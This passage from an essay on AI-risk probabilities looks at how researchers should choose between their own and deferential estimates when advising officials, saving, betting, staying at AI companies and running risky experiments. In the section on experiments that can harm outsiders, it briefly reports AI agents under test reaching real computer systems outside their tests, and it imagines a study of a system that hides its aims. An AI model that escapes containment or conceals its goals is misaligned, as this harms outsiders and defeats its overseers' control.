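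The notes at the foot of the page don't correct that impression, because none of them gives the 10 to 20% figure. One criticizes the habit of giving a single probability of doom, and another corrects a remark Hinton makes earlier in the same video about how confident Yudkowsky is. The label is fair, but omitting the figure is misleading. The compilers could have fixed this with one more sentence, which would hardly have weakened their argument, since they also write that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would justify shutting down the field.

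The lower figure can mislead as well. JLW Newsletter (2026) presents Hinton (10 to 20%), Bengio (about 20%) and LeCun (less than 0.01%) as three experts who can't agree. Hinton's figure is a compromise that presumably already takes some account of the other two. A reader who averages the three gets about 12% using 15% for Hinton, and about 23% using 50%.

Figures about other events add to the confusion. Two weeks before METR posted its recording, BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024) reported another 50% figure from Hinton, this time for the chance that AI becomes cleverer than people. That could happen without a catastrophe, so it doesn't confirm the figure above 50% for the existential threat.

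### When the choice changes the advice

The official doesn't need an exact probability to decide on a policy. He needs to know whether the risk is high enough to justify the cost. If a policy cuts the risk by a fraction $r$ and costs a fraction $c$ of what a catastrophe would destroy, it is worth adopting when

$$p \times r > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{r}$$

where $p$ is the probability of catastrophe without the policy. A policy that cuts the risk by a tenth and costs 2% of the loss from catastrophe breaks even at a credence of 20%. If it costs only 0.5%, it breaks even at 5%.

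The table gives the policy's net benefit at each price, as a percentage of the loss from catastrophe.

| Credence in catastrophe | Net benefit if the policy costs 2% | Net benefit if it costs 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +3.0 | +4.5 |
| 26% | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| 14% | −0.6 | +0.9 |
| 10% | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| 2% | −1.8 | −0.3 |

A researcher whose impression is 50% and whose compromise is 10% would recommend the cheaper version whichever estimate she used. She has to choose between them for the more expensive version, because she would recommend it at 50% but not at 10%. The official who counted Paul's opinion twice would also get the more expensive version wrong, since he would reject it at 14% but adopt it at 26%, the average he would get by counting Paul once. If he instead combined the impressions by the geometric mean of odds, he would reject it at 12.5% even though he had counted correctly.

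The policymaker can therefore save everyone trouble by working out the threshold before he asks for advice. If the adviser knows that the threshold is 20%, she can say which of her estimates are above it and what would move them across it. She may also find that the probability of catastrophe isn't the main uncertainty. If the more expensive policy would cut the risk by only 4% of its current level, the threshold rises to 50%, so the policy's effectiveness matters as much as the probability of catastrophe.

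The calculation requires the probability of catastrophe without the policy, but people who estimate AI risk seldom say what they assume governments will do. A reply to a widely discussed essay on such estimates uses asteroids to show why this matters. If people were certain to deflect any asteroid on course for Earth, the overall chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to stop preparing to deflect one. A forecaster can leave human action out of an asteroid estimate but not out of an AI estimate, because people build the AI systems and companies already try to make their products controllable. Nora should at least tell the official whether her 50% assumes that he does nothing.

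### Recommending something both camps can accept

An adviser can sometimes avoid choosing between estimates by hedging, which means recommending a policy that does acceptably well whichever camp is right. Averaging the camps' probabilities is different, because the best policy at the average probability may look terrible to one camp.

Suppose the official is considering a moratorium that would halve the risk and cost 11% of the loss from catastrophe. He could instead fund a preparedness programme that would cut the risk by a twentieth and cost 0.05% of that loss. The net benefits of the two policies, again as percentages of the loss, are as follows.

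| Policy | If the risk is 50% | If it is 26% | If it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | +14.0 | +2.0 | −10.0 |
| Preparedness programme | +2.45 | +1.25 | +0.05 |

At the average estimate of 26%, the moratorium is the better option. But Paul thinks the moratorium would do great harm. He and Nora both think the programme is better than doing nothing, so an official who wants to hedge will choose the programme.

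In this example, most of the loss from hedging falls on Nora's view. If she is right, the programme gives up more than four-fifths of what the moratorium would have achieved. She could reasonably find that unacceptable, and then no hedge is available. An official may be able to reduce the loss by starting the programme now and preparing a moratorium that begins only if AI systems show agreed danger signs, provided those signs would appear early enough to be useful.

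Nora should also tell the official if she supports the programme only because she thinks it is the most a divided parliament will pass. Otherwise, he may think she sees no need for anything stronger.

### Whether officials should use these probabilities at all

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton, think officials should ignore estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that forecasters can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, none of which works for this risk.

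Forecasters can estimate some risks from past cases. An insurer, for example, can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and the estimate is good enough to set a price even if the choice of records changes it by 20%. AI catastrophe has no comparable record. People have suggested the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution as precedents, but a forecaster can't learn from either whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

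Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, even though it has never happened, because they know how the frequency of impacts falls as asteroids get bigger, and physics gives them a rough idea of the size that would cause a global disaster. Nobody has a theory like that for technological progress and the behaviour of governments.

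That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. The written explanations were mostly the sort of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligent machines.

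Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a good track record can make up for a missing explanation here, although it can in other cases. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a rival who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score, an examiner would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, and a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

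These enormous numbers depend on the mix of questions, since only one event in a hundred is rare enough for the forecasters to differ. An examiner could instead ask only about rare events. If a forecaster's estimate of 1% were right for each of 300 unrelated events, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of them happened. This test could therefore catch someone who habitually exaggerates small risks. It would still be hard to know whether he also exaggerates this one, so the lack of comparable cases is the stronger part of the argument.

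Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and in some circles a high estimate shows commitment to the cause. Scoring rules may also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty, so someone who is unsure has reason to aim high. A person who finds 0.01% and 10% equally plausible does best to report their average, about 5%. That average is also the correct figure to use when deciding whether to buy protection, so reporting it isn't really inflation.

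Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument doesn't depend on any of these details. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation they could accept, and that an expert's hunch doesn't provide one. They don't object to forecasting as research, and they accept that it may help companies and other private decision makers. In their view, a researcher may use her estimate for her own plans, but a state may not impose burdens on others because of it. People who keep two estimates usually say that one is more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor add that even an accurate estimate might not justify a law.

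*P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), from the podcast Doom Debates, attacked the essay for misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, which allows people to give a probability to anything they are unsure of. This criticism is partly misdirected, because Narayanan and Kapoor write that they don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events. They object that these particular estimates are poorly supported.

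Aryeh Englander, who replied to the essay on AI Snake Oil, made a better objection. The essay also states that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Englander asked how anyone could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. He was happy with the essay's proposal that governments choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, but he thought the policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

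The break-even calculation supports him. An official who agrees about the cost and effect of the more expensive policy in the earlier example, but still rejects it, is acting as if the risk were below 20%, even if he never writes a number down. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has to prove the case, so doing nothing needs no estimate. That rule is reasonable for laws whose benefits can wait, but much less attractive for a danger that might become impossible to correct. They acknowledge at the start of the essay that firm evidence may come too late.

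Words don't avoid the problem either. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her estimate was only 15%. They say this is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, and take it as evidence that numbers confuse people. It seems at least as good an argument for using numbers, since without the 15% nobody would have discovered how differently she and they used the word "optimist".

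The same pair develop their alternative in a later essay, Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They try to describe the median outcome and don't put probabilities on others. They recommend making society more resilient and treating reduced uncertainty as a goal in itself, and they warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make matters worse. According to Austin ML Journal Club's summary, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their measures include protecting democratic institutions, building the technical and political capacity for defence, and taking steps that help however AI develops. But some of the measures assume that AI remains under human control.

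Those last measures depend on one camp being right, so they aren't a hedge. The median outcome is also a poor guide to insurance, which people buy against unlikely disasters.

Advice without a number can depend just as heavily on a forecast. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, hosted by the World Bank, Narayanan advises policymakers to improve resilience and promote diffusion, meaning the spread of AI through the economy. His closing slides also say that AI's transformative effects will take decades and that preparation for catastrophic risks is on track. Someone who expects those effects within a few years might agree about resilience but think that promoting diffusion is reckless. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* forecasts a profound jump in AI's capabilities within two to ten years and disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. An official who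 receives only the recommendations can't see that they depend on a disputed forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor are most convincing about how experts should present estimates. They want forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind every figure, and they think officials should ignore surveys that only report averages. A bare 26% from Nora would not meet that standard. If she gave both impressions, her reasons for trusting Paul, and the arguments behind her 50%, the official could explain her estimate to the public, even if he decided it didn't justify a law.

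### Speaking as an advocate or as a witness

Nora may also work from a conviction that is more definite than either of her estimates. In her papers, she might write without qualification that advanced AI systems will seek power. If she repeats that sentence to a committee, the members may take it as an established result.

In *Endorsement and Assertion*, Fleisher explains why the sentence can be acceptable in one place and not in the other. His real-life example is Greger Larson, an evolutionary biologist at Oxford. Larson and his colleagues wrote that genetics and archaeology "reveal" that dogs had two separate origins. When a journalist asked how confident he was, Larson said 7 out of 10 if he was being bold, and added that they had no conclusive proof.

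Fleisher's distinction between reporting evidence and defending a theory applies even within a single argument, such as this one from an imaginary biologist, Gerry:

1. If a DNA test on fossils gives a certain result, people domesticated dogs twice.
2. She ran the test and got that result.
3. Therefore people domesticated dogs twice.

Gerry needs very good grounds for reporting the test result. For the other two claims, it is enough that she rationally endorses the theory.

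Fleisher bases this on an account of conversation in which speakers keep a shared stock of accepted claims. To assert something is to propose adding it to the stock. If nobody objects, it is added, so a colleague who disagrees has to speak up and give reasons. Overconfident assertions can therefore help a field by provoking the objections that test them. He thinks researchers share an understanding of which questions are about evidence and which are still open to debate, though they rarely state it.

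At a hearing, this safeguard may be missing. A legislator who knows little about AI can't challenge Nora's claim about power-seeking, and if Nora is the only witness, nobody else will. The claim then enters the shared stock as though it were an experimental result. Fleisher limits his permission to research settings and notes that testimony in court must meet an especially high standard. Testimony to a legislature seems closer to court testimony than to a conference talk, since people may act on it without checking it.

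His comparison with a courtroom helps to mark the boundary. A defence lawyer may argue that her client is innocent even when everyone knows she doubts it, though saying that she doesn't believe it would ruin her case. An expert witness may not do the same, because the court relies on him to say what he thinks and how sure he is. A campaigner for or against AI regulation is like the lawyer, and officials can discount what she says if she is open about her role, but a researcher they invite for her expertise is like the witness.

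Nora can still report her independent impression. If she tells a committee that she reads the arguments as supporting an estimate of 50%, she is describing her own assessment, and she is well placed to know whether the description is true. She shouldn't present the number as a finding of her field or substitute her working conviction for it. Fleisher admits that researchers may sometimes misjudge which kind of assertion a setting calls for, but he thinks they are reliable enough most of the time. Legislators have had no practice at telling the kinds apart, so the witness has to tell them which kind each claim is.

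## Personal decisions and research that is itself risky

A researcher with two estimates also has to choose between them when she makes her own decisions, such as how much to save or which job to take. She bears most of the loss if she saves too little, but training a more capable AI system in order to study it may harm strangers if she is mistaken.

### Saving for retirement

Nate Soares hasn't paid into his retirement account for about ten years. According to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, he puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 50%, though he doesn't think it is inevitable and works to prevent it. David Krueger, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Evitable, also gives a figure above 50%. Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen* reports that Krueger has turned down lucrative jobs in the AI industry,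 chosen not to have children and spends no time planning his pension.

Both men were among six AI safety experts in a Business Insider report, which Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* summarizes. The other four have not cut back on saving. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who founded the policy nonprofit Balsa Research, puts the chance of catastrophe in his lifetime at about 70%, but he still plans for retirement, partly for his own and his family's peace of mind. Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI, puts it at 15% over the next several decades and saves more than he used to. Andreas Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind, thinks a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 is quite likely within five years without better precautions, but he has not changed his finances.

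Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives the highest estimate, 99.9% over the next century unless humanity changes course. He still saves as much as he can, because he doesn't want to be poor if the catastrophe never happens. That reason alone wouldn't justify saving much, since he would be giving up spending now for a one-in-a-thousand chance of using the money later. But the decision depends as much on when a catastrophe happens as on how likely it is, and because his figure covers a hundred years, he may well expect to retire first.

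Suppose Lena is 35 and earns €50,000 a year after tax. Her independent impression is that there is a 50% chance of AI killing everyone, and her all-things-considered credence is 10%. To keep the sums simple, assume that the catastrophe happens in exactly ten years or not at all. If it doesn't happen, she will work until 65 and live until 85. She has no other pension, her investments only keep up with inflation, and a 10% rise in spending is worth the same to her whether she is rich or poor. If she spends $c_1$ a year for the first ten years and $c_2$ a year for the next forty, she should maximize

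$$10\ln c_1 + 40(1-p)\ln c_2 \quad\text{where}\quad 10c_1 + 40c_2 = 1{,}500{,}000$$

and $p$ is her credence in catastrophe. The best plan sets $c_2 = (1-p)\,c_1$. At 10%, she should spend about €32,600 a year for now and save the other €17,400. At 50%, she should spend her whole salary and save nothing, as Soares does.

The next table compares these plans with one in between. It measures each loss as the cut in every year's spending that Lena would find equally bad.

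| Plan | Yearly spending until 45 | Yearly spending after 45 | Loss if she should have used 10% | Loss if she should have used 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save for a 10% risk | €32,600 | €29,300 | 0 | 3.5% |
| Save €10,000 a year | €40,000 | €27,500 | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Save nothing yet | €50,000 | €25,000 | 3.2% | 0 |

If Lena fully trusts her 10% estimate, she should base her savings on it. But she may doubt how she reached it, since two reasonable ways of averaging the same opinions can give 1.6% and 10%. In that case, the middle plan protects her at fairly low cost if the figure is wrong.

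The two possible mistakes cost about the same in this example because Lena, at 45, still has twenty years of salary ahead to make up for lost time. Gleave worries that he might not have those years, because AI could take his job without killing anyone. If that happened to Lena at 45, she would have about €174,000 under the first plan and nothing under the last. So someone who expects powerful AI soon may have a reason to save more, even if she also fears extinction. Gleave has put some of his money into companies that should profit from AI, such as the chipmaker Micron, and about half into broad share indexes. If AI disappoints, he says, he will lose money on the AI companies but have many more years of wages to replace it.

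Saving too little would also be worse if Lena had a child, since the child would share her poverty without having chosen the gamble. The decision whether to have a child is harder to hedge. She can start saving at 45, but by then she may be unable to have children, so waiting to decide could mean never having one.

People can also save without locking the money away. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Marketplace (2023) that he wasn't paying into his 401(k), a US pension account that usually carries a penalty for early withdrawals, because he wanted access to his money in a disaster.

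If only Lena stands to lose, nobody else could complain if she lived by her 50% figure, but that doesn't make it a good choice. If she thinks 10% is more accurate, then by her own reckoning she is giving up the equivalent of 3.2% of her spending. She might accept that loss to live in line with how the world looks to her, just as Mowshowitz saves partly for peace of mind. She should also check that nobody else would share the loss, because a partner, a relative or the state may have to support her in old age.

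### What bets reveal

A public bet might show which credence guides someone's decisions. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks AI won't end the world, and in 2017 he bet Eliezer Yudkowsky that it wouldn't do so before 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030 (Caplan, 2017).

Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky would break even at a credence of 50%, but he can invest the $100. If an investment grows by a factor $R$ after inflation before he has to repay double, he breaks even at

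$$p = 1 - \frac{R}{2}$$

At 5% a year for nearly 13 years, $R$ is about 1.88, so he breaks even at about 6%. Someone with Lena's two estimates could accept the bet based on either one, so accepting it would not show which one she was using.

A shorter bet is a better test. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a bet in which Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Greg Colbourn supports. Colbourn owes Grilo €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. Grilo calculates that investments would grow by a factor of about 1.2 in that time, which puts the break-even probability of catastrophe at 40%. Lena would take Colbourn's side of the bet if she acted on her 50% estimate, but not if she acted on her 10% estimate.

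Even so, people bet for other reasons. Colbourn thought there was about a 50% chance that he would never have to repay, but he said his main aim was to get people to take the danger seriously. A commenter objected that bets made for publicity are a poor guide to what people believe. That seems right, since a campaigner may accept an expected loss to get publicity. The bet is also weak evidence of what Grilo believes. He puts the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million, but he could have accepted the same terms if his estimate were 30%.

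Colbourn has since made a smaller bet with Caplan. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan adds that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and that he has never met any who said they were doing this. Lena's example partly supports him. At 50% she has no reason to borrow, but at 70% she would want to spend about €68,000 a year and borrow €18,000 of it. However, few banks would lend on those terms, and someone who expects a catastrophe may care more about preventing it than about enjoying herself beforehand.

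Bets on a catastrophe are hard to collect on afterwards, but people can bet on an earlier sign instead. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (MacAskill, Albanie and colleagues, 2026) records a bet on whether US output per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, at any point up to the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on this happening, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. At those odds, the first side breaks even at a credence of 20%. The bet can pay out before any catastrophe, but it tests beliefs about growth, and people can expect explosive growth without expecting a catastrophe.

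Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought AI companies were gambling with people's lives. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had worked there for four months and left two months before he would have received any shares, so he could say that he no longer gained from raising the company's value. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he said. It doesn't show what probability he acted on, because resigning, unlike placing a bet, involves no agreed odds, and because he still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

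Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Coxon also claimed executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, they are doing what Soares complained of, and their public statements may not match either of their estimates.

### Staying, leaving and signing

Coxon and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, seem to agree about the danger. Hubinger publicly backed Coxon's warning, repeated his estimate that the risk is more than 10% within a decade, and said that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but he stayed at the company. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon objects that researchers can see the danger but carry on because they think a competitor would move faster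 if they stopped.

Two people can make opposite choices here without disagreeing about the risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is $p$. A safety researcher who joins a company reduces it by a fraction $a$ through her work and raises it by a fraction $b$ by helping the company move faster. The overall change is

$$p\,(b-a)$$

If $a$ is larger than $b$, joining lowers the risk whether $p$ is 10% or 50%. Her credence in catastrophe affects how much is at stake, but not whether she should join. That credence matters more to someone whose job brings other benefits, such as new medicines, because he has to weigh those against the added risk.

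A safety researcher risks basing her estimates of $a$ and $b$ on her working conviction. If she has spent years defending a research programme, she probably overestimates how much it helps. Because her choice of employer may affect everyone, she should base both numbers on her all-things-considered view, which takes into account how much critics of her programme think it helps.

The computer scientist Cal Newport found the replies from current staff more shocking than the resignation, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. His reaction is easy to understand, although Hubinger's 10% refers to the danger to the world, not how much he adds to it. A safety researcher may reduce the danger by staying, but she still owes the public a reason to think so, and saying that somebody else would do her job isn't enough.

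Everyone can also give that reason at once. Each employee can say that her departure would change almost nothing, and each company can say the same about a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

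In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies issued a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) later quoted him as writing that racing ahead at all costs seems absurd given the stakes.

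The signers disagree widely about the risk. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list, includes 70 of their comments. Nate Kratzer of Meta thinks good outcomes are most likely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't believe the current pace is dangerous yet. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell calls it "an insane and suicidal thing" to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them. David Clyde, who helps train OpenAI's models, fears every future he can see without a negotiated slowdown soon.

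They could all sign because the statement asks only for the ability to slow down, which makes it a hedge. But hedges can have drawbacks. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, signed while warning that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands. Signers can also keep building AI in the meantime. Coxon signed, and six weeks later he had left and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), was calling on other staff to rethink their work.

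### Experiments that can harm outsiders

Philosophers usually defend working convictions with examples in which the research itself is harmless. Ellie, for example, can spend ten years on the wrong theory of moth wings without hurting anyone. AI research is not always harmless. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents they were testing had reached real computer systems outside the tests. In a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote that such behaviour should serve as a warning and that companies should coordinate to slow down.

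Alarm about AI may not make a researcher careful when her own research is risky. Suppose she wants to train a more capable system to find out whether it hides its aims. The more firmly she believes that such systems are coming, the more urgent the study seems. She may also accept that her team's safeguards will contain the system, which makes the study look safe.

Say the study is worth 1 if the safeguards hold and does 100 times as much harm if they fail. After three years of building them, she works on the assumption that they fail one time in a thousand. Once she counts other people's doubts and the record of similar tests, she thinks they fail one time in twenty. The expected values are

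$$0.999 \times 1 - 0.001 \times 100 \approx 0.9$$

$$0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 100 = -4.05$$

A researcher deciding whether to run a risky study would go ahead if she acted on her working conviction, but refuse if she acted on her all-things-considered credence. The study is worth doing only if the chance that her safeguards fail is below about 1%, and few people can judge their own safeguards that precisely.

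Publishing a method adds another problem, because publication can't be undone. Imagine that ten teams separately discover a technique that would do more harm than good if published. Each team has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding it is safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. The majority on Ash's logic team could overrule one person's mistake, but here one team's mistake is enough to make the technique public, so a team that wants to publish should ask why the other nine haven't.

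### Where to draw the line

Bratman let people accept different claims in different contexts, and Fleisher confined endorsement to research. Neither limit settles these cases, because training a model to study it is research and can still hurt people outside the field. It would be better to draw the line by who bears the consequences. A researcher could choose her questions and arguments based on her working conviction, but use her all-things-considered credence for anything that exposes other people to harm.

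Comparing Lena with Omar shows the drawback of this. Both have an all-things-considered credence of 10%, but Omar's own impression of the risk is 0.1%. He wants to train a larger model for medical research. He expects benefits worth 0.05% of what a catastrophe would destroy, and critics convince him that the project would raise the risk of catastrophe by one hundredth of its current level. By the same kind of break-even calculation an official would use, the project is worthwhile if the risk is below 5%. Omar would start the project if he acted on his own impression, but under the rule he must use the 10% figure and not start it.

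If he is right about AI, delay makes sick people wait longer for treatments with no real gain in safety, so he can fairly object that delay exposes people to harm too. The rule should therefore apply to benefits as well as dangers, and he should ask what informed people expect the model to do for medicine. He can still argue in print that fears of AI are exaggerated and look for evidence that they are.

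Lena wants to run a hazardous safety experiment. She thinks it would cut the risk of catastrophe by a thousandth of its current level but cause expected damage to outsiders equal to 0.03% of what a catastrophe would destroy. The experiment is worthwhile only if the risk is above 30%, so she would run it if she put the risk at 50% but not if she put it at 10%. If her own estimate of 50% is right, following the rule means giving up knowledge that the world badly needed. She can still study the question in safer ways, publish her theory, and tell people her own estimate.

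She can also resign based on her own impression if she is the one who bears the consequences. But if she is the only person checking a dangerous system, leaving would put others at risk, and she should base her decision on the 10% figure.

When research could harm other people, the rule has a justification that doesn't depend on conciliation being true. The people at risk haven't agreed to rely on the researcher's reading of the evidence, and they can't check it. This justification applies even if, as a steadfast researcher will object, the rule makes people who have read the evidence correctly act on other people's mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments, but not private decision makers, must give people reasons they can accept. A company whose experiment could harm strangers seems closer to a government than to a person planning her pension.

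A more serious weakness of the rule is that it restrains only people who already defer. Someone who puts the risk below 0.01% and sees no reason to adjust for other people's views has no second estimate to use. Even a researcher who tries to comply may misjudge what neutral colleagues think, as the debaters and bargainers did. In medicine, an ethics committee has to approve the trial of a new drug, so the decision isn't left to a doctor who believes in it. AI experiments that could affect outsiders also need reviewers who have no stake in the result and can weigh the researcher's impression alongside other people's.

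Reviewers would also have to examine the claim that a rival will run the same experiment anyway. This is sometimes true, and then one company's restraint protects nobody unless others follow. But the claim needs the same outside check as claims about the safeguards, because it is convenient for a company to believe. Coxon told Axios that he sometimes saw what might be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead.
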